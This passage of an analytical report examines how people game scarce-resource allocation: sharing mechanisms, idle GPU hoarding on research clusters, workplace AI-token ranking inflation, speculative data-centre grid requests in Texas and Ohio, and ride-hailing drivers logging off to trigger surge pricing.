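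Zahedi and Freeman propose a stricter condition called credit fairness. A user's fair share in a round is its own contribution plus any credits it has earned, or minus any it owes. No user may receive more than its fair share while another user who wants more receives less than its own. Their mechanism, LendRecoup, first fills requests up to each user's fair share, then gives any surplus to the users who have received least. In the three-user example, the third user has two credits by the last round, so it gets all 3 units, and every user finishes with a total of 3.

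Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no rule that treats users alike can be credit fair, strategy-proof and free of waste at once. The proof is a five-round example in which a user gives up one unit in round 1 by claiming to need nothing, and then gains half a unit in round 2 and a whole unit in round 5. Any system that repays lenders gives users a reason to pose as lenders. LendRecoup guarantees only that a user can't gain in the current round by lying.

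The simulations tested the rules with 50 users over 500 rounds of 15 minutes each, using demand recorded on a Google cluster in 2011. Under Karma, with half of each contribution guaranteed, about 36% of users got less than they would have by keeping their machines to themselves, though the worst-off lost only about 4%. Under LendRecoup, nobody lost. Karma produced a smaller gap between the worst-off and best-off users relative to their contributions. The simulations treated the recorded demand as honest, so they cannot measure how much users would lie under either system.

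### Reserved GPUs that do little

GPUs are expensive and people queue for them, yet studies keep finding that they do little work.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, with activity on a Princeton University cluster recorded every tenth of a second. Over 10 days, 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied another university cluster, whose operators had divided it among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed older records from Adobe, where engineers worked in notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code piece by piece.

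| Study | GPUs | Period | How much the GPUs did | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 | 10 days, autumn 2024 | 29% of computing capacity | Median wait of nearly 2 hours for one GPU, 2 days for several |
| Wang and colleagues | 219 | One week | 19.8% of computing capacity | Median wait of 47 minutes for short jobs |
| Carver and colleagues | About 12,000 | June to August 2021 | Reserved GPUs active less than 19% of the time | GPUs reserved for the whole session |

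The Adobe figure counts all the time in which a GPU did anything, while the university figures also account for how much of each GPU was working. The two methods can give very different results. Sheinberg and colleagues compared two measures by running an endless loop on a GPU with 108 processing units, and found that the popular one can show 100% utilisation when only one unit is busy. An operator who relied on it could miss most of the idle capacity.

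### Hoarding, bursts and forgotten sessions

These studies mostly point to causes other than hoarding for low utilisation and long queues. Hoarding would be expected to produce both, and a researcher who has waited two days for several GPUs has a good reason not to give them back.

At Princeton, jobs that never used their GPUs took up only 2.82% of the reserved GPU time. Most of these jobs lasted less than a minute, and the users had probably requested a GPU by mistake or for a very small job. Idle jobs longer than eight hours, where hoarding is most likely, accounted for 2.15% of reserved time. Far more capacity went unused in jobs that did use their GPUs. Half of all jobs used less than 5% of their GPU's processing units on average, but the scheduler could only allocate whole GPUs.

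Large distributed jobs also pause while data moves between machines, which benefits no user. In one job that ran on 16 GPUs for 12 hours, every GPU sat idle for about one-seventh of the time while the machines synchronised. This added up to more than 20 hours of GPU time that other jobs could have used.

Users' estimates of running time look more suspicious, but their errors suggest poor guesses and safety margins more than an attempt to get ahead. Only about a fifth of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time. The errors went both ways, with about a third of jobs hitting their time limit, some of them intentionally, and many others finishing long before it. A user who asks for too much time also tends to wait longer, since the scheduler has to find a bigger gap.

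On the cluster that Wang and colleagues studied, fixed quotas caused part of the shortage. Groups submitted jobs in bursts during the day and used up their quotas, so further jobs had to wait. Between bursts, their capacity stood idle because other groups could not borrow it. This scarcity was artificial, even though no one was holding back machines.

The Adobe records come closest to showing users holding GPUs without using them. Nearly 70% of the GPUs were idle for the entire session to which they were assigned. Here too, ordinary work habits explain much of the idleness. Half the tasks took two minutes or less, and users typically spent several minutes editing code between them. Carver and colleagues add that many notebook users leave sessions running to avoid the hassle of shutting them down. Neglecting to release a GPU is different from holding it for fear of a shortage, but the next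 user in the queue cannot tell which is happening.

In a blog post about its own research clusters, Nvidia lists similar causes: data-processing jobs that never needed a GPU, stalled jobs, slow downloads and abandoned sessions. It also found a pattern that looks more like hoarding. Because the clusters limited how long a job could run, users submitted long chains of follow-on jobs in advance and kept their claims to future capacity by leaving those jobs in the queue after they no longer needed them. The post doesn't establish whether users feared a shortage or simply forgot to cancel.

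These utilisation studies are strong evidence of waste but weak evidence of hoarding, because they do not test whether users respond to scarcity. If users hoard GPUs, they should keep idle ones for longer when the queue is long, even for the same kind of work. A better test would check for this, much as Bray and colleagues checked whether supermarkets ordered more when the warehouse ran low.

### Remedies and the metrics they create

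One remedy is to lend out idle reserved GPUs and take them back on demand. Runway, a company that makes video-generation models, does this on its research clusters. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) gives an example in which three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and none. A shared queue can borrow the 64 idle GPUs. When a team wants its GPUs back, the system stops the borrowers' jobs (preemption). Runway reports that utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points.

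Reclaiming the GPUs can take 20 to 30 minutes because the interrupted jobs have to shut down properly. A team that can't wait that long therefore has a reason to fill its idle GPUs with pointless work so that nobody can borrow them. Kafonek and Dorsey don't report any such behaviour. Their main difficulty was that the software tracked quotas, which sometimes didn't match the machines that were actually free, so it approved jobs that had nowhere to run.

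Wang and colleagues combine borrowing with a score for each group:

score = guaranteed GPUs received / the smaller of (quota, guaranteed GPUs requested).

The group with the lowest score goes first. Requests above the quota don't count in the formula, so a group gains nothing by asking for a thousand GPUs. But a group could still gain by inflating its demand below the quota. Suppose two groups each have a quota of 20 GPUs, need 10 and have 8. Both score 0.8. If one submits filler jobs for another 10 GPUs, its score drops to 0.4 and it moves ahead. However, the filler jobs count against the group's own quota and may run before its real ones.

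In simulations based on past jobs, the system reached 70.6% utilisation and cut average queueing time by 46% compared with the best similar alternative. These simulations don't capture how users might change the jobs they submit in response to a new rule.

Another remedy is to cancel idle jobs. Nvidia classed a job as idle after an hour without GPU activity. A program called the "job reaper" then ended jobs that stayed idle too long, though users could adjust the threshold. Nvidia also cancelled follow-on jobs that nobody needed any more, and showed researchers how much GPU time they were wasting. Waste from idle GPUs fell from about 5.5% to about 1%.

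That is a large improvement, and much of it is probably real, since many of the causes were accidents. But Nvidia used the same measurement to choose which jobs to cancel and to calculate the improvement. A user who wanted to keep an idle GPU could run a trivial calculation every 50 minutes, and the job would no longer count as idle under the one-hour definition. Nvidia measured activity with a fairly coarse indicator and planned to switch to a more precise one. That would make faking harder, because a loop of trivial calculations would have to occupy the whole GPU to look fully busy, but the new indicator still wouldn't distinguish such a loop from useful work.

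Carver and colleagues' system assigns GPUs to a notebook only while the notebook is running code that needs them, so it doesn't have to judge whether a session is idle. It keeps copies of the notebook on three machines so that at least one is likely to have a GPU free. In tests on a 17.5-hour workload, it saved more than 1,187 GPU-hours. Users have less opportunity to hoard GPUs, though they could still hold on to one by keeping some code running. Honest users would also have less reason to hoard, because they could usually get a GPU back quickly and so would be less afraid to give it up.

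### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026, some workplaces ranked employees by how much they used AI. Some employees ran up their usage to climb the rankings, and caps on usage followed. Running up usage this way became known as "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, in which AI companies measure usage.

The busy-loops at the search company worked much like inflating a count of AI tokens. An employer who wants staff to get more done with AI can't easily observe that, but can count the tokens they use. An employee can raise the count by asking for long answers nobody will read, or by leaving an AI agent running on a task that doesn't matter. Checking the count for false reports would find nothing wrong, because the tokens were really used.

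A ranking is also harder to satisfy than a target. Users could stop at 80% utilisation, but an employee's rank depends on everyone else's usage, so each increase gives colleagues a reason to use more too. This resembles the case of the two users who kept raising their requests for 100 units, except that here the employer pays for every increase.

A cap limits the bill but turns AI usage into something employees must ration. It also applies to all usage, so an employee with a large, legitimate project may reach the limit as quickly as one padding the count. If unused allowance expires at the end of the month, employees have a reason to use it up even if they don't need it, especially if they expect the employer to base next month's cap on this month's usage.

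## Electricity grids: speculative connection requests from data centres

Companies that build data centres have asked for far more electricity than grids can supply. Like shops that inflate their orders when they expect rationing, they have a reason to request more than they will use. They request power by joining a connection queue, and until recently a place in it cost very little.

### Why developers file for sites they won't use

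A large data centre can draw as much power as a city, so its developer must first ask the local utility for a connection, naming a site and an amount of power. Engineers then study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and what upgrades it would require. If the developer accepts the result, it signs a contract and the utility builds the connection. This process can take years. Utilities have often worked through requests roughly in the order they arrived.

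A developer that waits until it has permits, money and a customer may end up behind a rival in the queue that filed two years earlier with much vaguer plans. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that developers protect themselves by filing for several sites and building at only one. Each request works like a financial option, because the developer can go ahead later but doesn't have to.

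Suppose a developer wants to build one 300-megawatt (MW) data centre that would earn it $100 million, and each possible site has a 40% chance of working out. One request gives a 40% chance of building, a second raises it to 64%, and a third to 78%. Each request adds less than the one before, so the developer should keep filing until the next request would cost more than it adds. The table assumes that tying up money costs 8% a year.

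| Cost of each request | Requests worth filing | Total power requested |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 fee | 10 | 3,000 MW |
| $300,000 fee, plus a $15 million deposit returned after a year | 7 | 2,100 MW |
| $15 million charge, never returned | 2 | 600 MW |

In every row the developer uses at most 300 MW. A refundable deposit discourages spare requests much less than a charge of the same size. Real developers would probably file fewer requests than the table shows, because the sites' chances of success are linked, and a slump in demand for AI computing would make them all fail at once.

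Developers who do this are hoarding claims to electricity rather than electricity itself. They don't have to misreport anything, since they may be willing to build at any of the sites. Stanciuc also attributes the problem more to the incentives in the process than to deliberate deception. The queue still misleads planners about demand, as duplicate bookings mislead a restaurant.

### Requests and real capacity in Texas

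In 2023, data centres and other large users had asked to connect about 48 gigawatts (GW) of demand to the Texas grid. By August 2026 the total exceeded 474 GW, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). Data centres account for about 90% of that total, which is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the amount under study nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW.

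Most of these requests are at a very early stage. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sorted them by progress in April 2026. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the figures.

| Stage, April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
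| Met ERCOT's study requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 1% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1% |
| Total | 445.8 | |

The first row shows how much of the apparent shortage comes from requests that have had little scrutiny. An early-stage request can still be genuine, since every real project starts without a study.

The grid does have a physical limit, because new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, said that keeping up with current demand could mean quadrupling the grid in five years, which he called unrealistic. Firmer commitments are also large compared with the grid's record peak, which is below 95 GW. By early 2026 one utility, AEP Texas, had contracts for 41 GW of additional load through 2030, mostly for data centres. Capacity would therefore probably be tight even if every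 speculative request disappeared.

The amount of load the grid can safely lose is also limited. Some data centres disconnect themselves when the voltage dips. In June 2026 ERCOT reported that four groups of large users could drop more than 3.2 GW in a single disturbance, enough to upset the balance between supply and demand.

Speculative requests make these limits harder to manage. Engineers spend time on projects that nobody will build, while other developers wait for their studies. Planners also have to choose routes for new lines years in advance. ERCOT considered discounting the requests based on the fraction of earlier projects that had connected as expected. This could correct the total, but it wouldn't show which sites will need power. ERCOT instead recommended planning around projects that qualify for "Batch Zero", a single study of all eligible large projects.

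Studying projects together also reduces the advantage of filing first. But Batch Zero had application deadlines in July 2026, and a deadline can push developers to file before they are ready.

### The Texas freeze

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no data centre project may move forward until the audit is complete. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving new data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 75 MW or more. Smaller sites and other large customers, such as factories, can still connect.

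About 300 projects face verification. According to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), many developers qualified for Batch Zero partly on sworn statements that they had ordered equipment, hired contractors and found a customer. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders and contracts, and plans to inspect some sites. Some developers must also disclose any substantially similar requests, which could reveal duplicates. Anyone who fails verification or doesn't reply loses their place in Batch Zero.

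Of these tests, a contract with a builder is stronger evidence than control of a site, because the contract is costly to fake. ERCOT accepts an option to buy land as site control, and a developer can hold cheap options on several plots. Technical data are also hard to interpret. Only about 18% of the 290 computer models that developers submitted were acceptable on first review, but many of the faults may reflect confusion about a new process, since ERCOT noted that developers had submitted their data in widely varying ways.

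The freeze can't be read simply as a response to speculative requests. The audit also covers water use, noise, tax breaks and ownership, and ERCOT had already planned a similar check for later in the process. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that Abbott was running for re-election and that 56% of Texans polled in June opposed data centres in their communities.

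The Texas audit has also created an artificial shortage. Seventeen large projects, with an eventual peak demand of 6.6 GW, have to wait even though they had passed every stage except ERCOT's final approval and are among the least likely to be speculative. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

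The freeze was still in place in early December. ERCOT planned to file its audit findings on 10 December, a week before the state's Public Utility Commission was due to meet. On 7 December, Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) still listed the report as forthcoming. The delay will continue after the audit. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reported that an ERCOT official told the commission the Batch Zero study would miss its deadline of 9 April 2027.

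The commission has softened its plans to charge for connections. Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the earlier proposal, which combined study fees of $100,000 to $300,000 with financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. Developers would then have paid a further non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt when they signed a connection agreement. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that in September 2026 the commission dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power.

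For a 300 MW project, $50,000 per megawatt comes to $15 million, the amount in the earlier example. Developers would have owed the abandoned fee only after the study, so it would have done little to stop them from filing for many sites, though it would have discouraged them from signing agreements for sites they didn't expect to use.

### Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, created something close to a natural experiment when it sharply raised the price of holding a place in its queue. By summer 2025, it had stopped accepting new data centre commitments in central Ohio. Fifty customers were asking for 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025, state regulators approved a new tariff for data centres of 25 MW or more.

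AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires a developer to control a site, for which an option on the land is enough, and to pay for a study. The study costs between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the project's size, and a developer that doesn't pay within 45 days loses its place in the queue.

The larger costs come later. Developers must agree to repay all of the utility's construction costs if they cancel the project or delay it by more than a year. They also sign a contract that lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for demand to build up.

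Under the contract, a data centre pays a minimum bill whether or not it uses the power. For a site above about 117 MW, the minimum is 85% of the contracted capacity. A developer that contracts for 300 MW and turns out to need only 100 MW must still pay as though its demand were 255 MW. The percentage is lower for smaller sites; a 50 MW site pays for at least 36 MW. Unlike a flat fee, the minimum bill rises with the amount requested, which discourages exaggeration. Developers still have some room to exaggerate, since one that needs 255 MW can contract for 300 MW and face a minimum bill no higher than the bill for its actual demand.

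A customer without strong credit and plenty of cash must also provide collateral or a guarantee worth half of its minimum charges over the whole contract. A customer can leave early only from five years after the build-up period, and must then pay another three years of minimum charges.

The tariff also closes two loopholes. AEP Ohio adds together the new sites of affiliated companies when it calculates the minimum bill, so a developer can't lower the bill by splitting a project among subsidiaries. A customer may pass up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but neither side may pay for the capacity itself. Otherwise speculators could contract for scarce capacity to resell it.

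After regulators approved the tariff, the queue shrank in two steps. *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (AEP, 2025), a presentation by AEP Ohio's parent company, covers the first step. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) gives the starting figure of 30 GW and the latest figure.

| Date | GW | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 30 | Requests from 50 data centre customers |
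| September 2025 | 38 | AEP's total for the Ohio queue |
| September 2025 | 13.0 | Projects that had requested a paid study |
| February 2026 | 5.6 | Data centre demand that remained |

AEP doesn't explain why its figure for the original queue is 38 GW when others give 30 GW. The larger figure may include requests outside the group of 50 customers, or requests that arrived later. The choice of figure makes little difference to the result. The first step cut the queue by 57% from 30 GW or 66% from 38 GW, and by February the total reduction was 81% or 85%, respectively.

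The 5.6 GW is most likely the capacity in signed contracts. AEP expected to send the first contracts by November 2025, and customers had 60 days to sign.

The study fee in the first step was small. For the average request of 600 MW, the maximum fee of $100,000 came to about $170 per megawatt. Developers who gave up their places to avoid it can't have valued them highly. But they also knew that minimum bills and collateral would follow, so the fall doesn't show what a study fee would achieve alone.

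After Exelon, which owns several large utilities in the eastern United States, tightened its collateral requirements, its pipeline of data centre projects fell by 40%. That pipeline contained only projects that Exelon had classed as highly probable, so even Exelon seems to have overestimated how many were serious.

Other utilities have adopted similar rules. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* counted 51 approved and 26 proposed tariffs and service rules for large customers as of the end of March 2026.

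### Was the missing demand real?

Developers were unwilling to keep more than 80% of Ohio's requests on the new terms, but this does not prove that all those requests were false. Some were probably duplicates or for projects that were unlikely to be built. Others may have come from developers who built elsewhere, reduced the size of their projects, or could no longer afford to build.

A general collapse in demand is an unlikely explanation, since requests in Texas kept growing while Ohio's queue shrank. But the growth in Texas also makes it harder to rule out that projects moved there. A developer with sites in both states could drop the Ohio request once it became expensive and keep the cheaper one in Texas. The dropped request may have been a spare, or the tariff may have driven away a project that would otherwise have been built in Ohio. AEP Ohio's totals don't show which happened, so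 investigators would have to match owners and projects across utilities. The Texas audit collects some of the information they would need, but only for Texas.

The tariff could also have priced out real projects. Analysts at Enverus, an energy research firm, estimated that rates like AEP Ohio's could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data centre and halve the number of new requests, Utility Dive reports. A large technology company could absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. The collateral rule adds to this advantage by exempting companies with high credit ratings and ample cash. A smaller developer with a real customer may therefore have to withdraw, while a wealthy one can still afford to hold a spare place. Enverus also said that utilities could connect the remaining projects sooner because they would have fewer requests to process.

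Ohio's manufacturers argue that forecasts of data centre demand remain too high even after AEP Ohio's cut from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to Utility Dive. AEP's own figures partly support them. AEP normally counts a new project in its forecast only after the customer has signed an agreement, but in September 2025 it made an exception for the Ohio queue. It multiplied the 13 GW for which developers had requested studies by 85%, to match the minimum bill, and added the resulting 11.1 GW to the long-term forecast it presented to PJM, the regional grid operator. The same calculation for the 5.6 GW that remained in February gives about 4.8 GW.

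Utilities may have a financial reason to prefer high forecasts. Regulators generally let American utilities earn a return on the money they invest in lines and substations, so a forecast of rapid growth can justify more investment and more profit. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that this profit model is one of the things stakeholders think complicate efforts to remove speculative projects. AEP Ohio's conduct is mixed evidence. It proposed the tariff that cut its own queue, which a company interested only in a high forecast would have avoided. But it also counted developers who had committed to little more than a study fee, and it supplied nearly all the figures that outsiders use to judge the tariff's success.

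## Ride-hailing: drivers who log off to raise prices

In the cases so far, people overstated their demand for a scarce resource, but in ride-hailing, drivers can gain by hiding some of the supply. Apps such as Uber and Lyft match riders with nearby drivers, who decide when to work. If enough drivers log off, the app registers a shortage and raises fares.

### How surge pricing works

An Uber fare consists mainly of a base cost and a surge fee. The base cost covers the pick-up, distance and time, much like a taxi fare. The surge fee rises when an area has too few drivers for its ride requests. Uber keeps the exact formula secret, according to *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020).

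A higher fare should lead some riders to wait or travel another way, and bring in drivers from elsewhere. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) explains that riders and drivers can both gain because the price affects how many drivers choose to work.

The app can't measure how many people are willing to drive, so it uses the number of drivers online as a proxy. A driver who logs off for two minutes while waiting for a better fare looks the same as one who has gone home.

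### The log-offs at Reagan National Airport

In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, DC, were exploiting surge pricing. *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes a parking lot where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then switched them back on once the fare had risen. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes one driver as saying that they logged off five minutes before planes landed and that the surge added $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

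The drivers created artificial scarcity by withholding supply, as Brazil did when it burned coffee in the 1930s. Unlike Brazil, they destroyed nothing and gave up only a minute or two, without leaving the lot.

The drivers said they did it because their pay was too low, and complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of the fare. Lyft treated the reports as allegations of fraud and said drivers could lose their accounts for such behaviour. A drivers' group replied that drivers were working within the companies' terms. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

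Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reports that drivers confirmed the same tactic was being used across the United States. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) describes a 2016 online forum post in which a driver proposed putting up a sign at Los Angeles airport telling others to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level.

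Drivers' admissions are good evidence of intent, which is usually the hardest part of gaming to establish, but weaker evidence of how common the tactic was or how much drivers earned from it.

### When a log-off pays

Suppose 20 drivers serve 20 riders at $10 each. Drivers then log off briefly, which raises the fare to $16, and some riders give up. The last column uses an assumed cost to the driver of $3 per trip for fuel and wear.

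| | Fare | Riders who remain | Total fares | Total after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log-off | $10 | 20 | $200 | $140 |
| Log-off, weak reaction | $16 | 15 | $240 | $195 |
| Log-off, strong reaction | $16 | 12 | $192 | $156 |

If 15 riders remain, the drivers collect $240 instead of $200. If only 12 remain, they collect $192 and the tactic fails. In general, a log-off raises total fares only if

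share of riders lost < (new fare − old fare) / new fare.

Here the limit is 6/16, or 37.5%, so total fares rise if seven of the 20 riders leave but fall if eight do. A small increase raises total fares only if a 1% rise in the fare drives away less than 1% of riders. Running costs make log-offs more attractive, because drivers save money on the trips they don't make. With costs of $3 a trip, the drivers as a group are better off even with the strong reaction.

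Airports at night suit the tactic because riders have few alternatives. After a concert or sports match, some riders walk out of the surge zone to find a cheaper ride, and *On Rider Strategic Behavior in Ride-Sharing Platforms* (Mulay, Sen and Ziani, 2024) finds that this reduces surge prices. Passengers who have just landed with luggage can't easily do this.

Drivers may not cooperate even if the group would gain. At $16, five of the 20 drivers have no passenger, and a driver who stays online while the others log off can take a rider at the higher fare before they return. Schröder and colleagues study this conflict in a game with two drivers and, on average, between one and two riders. If both drivers stay online, they charge the base fare and are equally likely to get a rider. If one logs off, the fare rises and the driver who stayed online is certain of a rider, while the other gets one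 only if there is a second rider. If both log off, the fare rises further and they again have equal chances when they return.

The next table applies their formula to a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge fee of $6. It shows each driver's average earnings, assuming that riders don't react to the price.

| Average number of riders | Both stay on | Only one logs off: driver who stays on | Only one logs off: driver who logs off | Both log off |
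|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $11.00 | $2.20 | $9.60 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $12.25 | $7.35 | $12.80 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.67 | $10.13 | $14.40 |

With 1.2 riders, each driver earns more by staying logged on whatever the other does, so neither logs off, though both would earn more if both did. With 1.8 riders, each earns more by logging off whatever the other does. With 1.6, a driver earns more by logging off only if the other does too, so the outcome depends on trust. A shared parking lot probably helps, since drivers can talk and see who is cooperating.

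When Schröder and colleagues let riders react to the price, fewer conditions favour log-offs. But they also find that a cap on the surge fee can encourage log-offs if riders are very sensitive to price. Suppose that without a cap, a log-off by the 20 drivers would push the fare to $24 and leave only eight riders, for a total of $192. A cap that stops the fare at $16 would keep 15 riders and make the log-off profitable. Drivers who watch the fare closely could get the same result without a cap by logging back on sooner. After the news reports, Uber limited the surge fee at Reagan National, but the fare kept surging in the evenings, now to the same level each time.

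### Searching for log-offs in price data

To find out whether this was happening elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents between 31 May and 25 June 2019. Sixty-three routes started at airports, and the rest at convention centres, train stations and other places in cities. The team requested a new price for each route every 2 to 30 seconds, over three to seven days per location.

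They first separated the surge fee from the rest of the fare. Uber supplied its per-mile and per-minute rates and the expected length and duration of each trip, so they could calculate the base cost and subtract it.

At Reagan National, the surge fee stayed high during commuting hours, when traffic jams keep drivers busy for longer. Between 8 pm and 2 am the roads were clear, but the fee repeatedly jumped and fell back. Schröder and colleagues compared these jumps with the number of seats on arriving planes, a rough measure of demand, and found no apparent correlation. This suggests the jumps came from changes in supply. But the lack of correlation is harder to reconcile with the driver's claim that they timed their log-offs to landings, unless planes arrived so often that almost any log-off would have been close to a landing.

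For the other locations, they looked for prices that moved in the same way. They divided each surge fee by the base cost, so that cheap and expensive routes were comparable, and calculated how much the result changed from one minute to the next. They then fitted two bell curves to these changes, a narrow one for the slow drift that comes with traffic and a wide one for sudden surges. The fit gives two numbers for each location, the share of price changes that are surges and the typical size of those surges. Both were high at Reagan National.

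The paper searched 137 routes but did not find signs of log-offs everywhere. Some locations, such as Brussels and Johannesburg, had no significant surges. San Francisco's airport had large but infrequent surges. The paper's main examples are Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two locations in New York, which had frequent, large surges like those at Reagan National, often in the evening.

Schröder and colleagues also simulated an airport with 160 drivers who log off for up to 20 minutes at a time whenever doing so raises their joint earnings. The simulation produced the same pattern seen at Reagan National, with long surges in commuting hours and short, repeated ones later. But the simulated drivers cooperated by design, so the result shows only that log-offs could cause the pattern.

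The price data can't prove collusion because they don't include the number of drivers online. A price may also jump because a train has arrived, or because a few trips have used up a small pool of drivers. Drivers may also log off individually when fares are low, without any agreement. The pricing software can cause cycles even when drivers don't act strategically. Yu and colleagues cite research in which a rule that switches between a high and a low price makes the supply of drivers swing back and forth. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to Reagan National does not directly imply that drivers caused all the surges.

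Uber could settle the question with its own records. If dozens of drivers at one location went offline within seconds of each other and returned together at a higher fare, coincidence would be unlikely. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher who had studied ride-hailing drivers, told Youn that only Uber could detect such patterns with near certainty.

Outsiders would probably find it harder to repeat the study today. Consumer Reports (2026) found that prices on some routes differed by as much as 50% between volunteers who looked them up at the same moment. A researcher who records one price per route could mistake a difference between customers for a change in supply.

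### Price cycles

Log-offs can also leave drivers worse off, even when they return to a higher fare. In the example with 20 drivers, the five without a passenger are still waiting after the log-off, and the app soon lowers the fare again because it detects a surplus of drivers.

Yu and colleagues model what happens when drivers do this repeatedly. Drivers and riders arrive in a city centre at steady rates. The platform aims for the fare that gives riders and drivers the greatest combined benefit, but it can change the fare only gradually. All the drivers log off when the fare falls to a lower threshold. With no drivers online, the platform raises the fare, and they all return when it reaches an upper threshold. More drivers have arrived in the meantime, so the platform now has too many. It lowers the fare to attract riders, and the cycle starts again.

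In one of their examples, rescaled here to dollars and minutes, one driver and five riders arrive each minute. The most each rider would pay above a driver's running costs is spread evenly between $0 and $10. At $8, one rider in five accepts, which is exactly enough to keep every driver busy. If drivers log off at $3 and return at $9, and the platform moves the fare by $1 a minute, the fare rises for six minutes while nobody is driving, then falls for six minutes while everyone is.

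Twelve drivers arrive during each cycle, and all of them have to find riders in the six minutes when drivers are online. That takes two riders a minute, twice the usual number, and the platform can attract them only by cutting the fare. More riders accept when the fare is low, so the average trip pays about $5.25 instead of $8. After the cost of waiting and driving to pick-ups, drivers as a group earn 78% less than at the steady fare. Riders as a group gain, because they take as many trips as before at a lower average fare. Real riders would gain less, because some would wait for drivers to return, and the model leaves out that waiting time.

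A driver gains nothing by staying online while the others log off, because the next rider could be anywhere in the area and the long drive to reach them would cancel out the benefit. Yu and colleagues prove that such cycles can be stable, meaning that no single driver gains by leaving. They also prove that in markets with many drivers close to riders, drivers earn less in total under every stable cycle than they would at the steady fare. The long drive doesn't explain cooperation in an airport lot, where every driver is about equally close to the next passenger, so the drivers at Reagan National may have depended more on trust.

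A price floor, a minimum below which the fare can't fall, removes these cycles because it stops the platform from clearing the backlog of drivers. For the cycle to repeat, everyone who arrived while the drivers were offline must get a trip before the next log-off. The average demand needed while drivers are online is

normal demand × (1 + speed at which the fare falls / speed at which it rises).

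If the fare rises and falls equally fast, the cycle requires twice the normal demand. In the example, demand doubles at $6, so any floor between $6 and the steady fare of $8 prevents the cycle. If the fare rises twice as fast as it falls, drivers spend less time offline and the cycle requires only 1.5 times normal demand, so the floor has to be above $7 to prevent it.

When too many drivers turn up for ordinary reasons, a floor makes the platform take longer to find them all riders. The proof covers only drivers who log off and return at fixed prices. It doesn't rule out more complicated strategies, or an occasional log-off before a busy flight.

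### Other remedies

Platforms could raise fares more slowly, so that drivers would have to wait longer for a surge. Yu and colleagues calculate that the fare would have to rise by less than about 33 cents a minute to make waiting unprofitable for a driver who earns $20 an hour. At that rate, a $6 surge would take more than 18 minutes to build, which is too slow to help much in a real shortage.

*Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (2023) compares two other remedies. The platform could pay bonuses large enough to remove the incentive to collude. In the example with 20 drivers and a weak reaction from riders, the bonuses would have to match the $40 gain from each log-off, or $2 per driver. Alternatively, the platform could impose a freeze period that keeps drivers from returning right after they log off. A log-off of a minute or two works only because drivers can return in time to collect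 the higher fare. According to the paper, a freeze of the right length ends collusion at no direct cost to the platform.

But a freeze also shuts out drivers who log off for a short break or lose their phone signal. If drivers log off together anyway, the freeze makes the shortage real. It also doesn't stop drivers from staying online and refusing trips. Yu and colleagues mention that food delivery drivers for DoorDash collectively declined jobs until the platform offered at least $7.

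A platform may not always want to stop log-offs. If it keeps a quarter of each fare, the log-off that raises total fares from $200 to $240 also raises the platform's income from $50 to $60. Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023), in *Hiding in plain sight*, model a platform that sets its prices and drivers' pay anticipating that drivers may hide supply.

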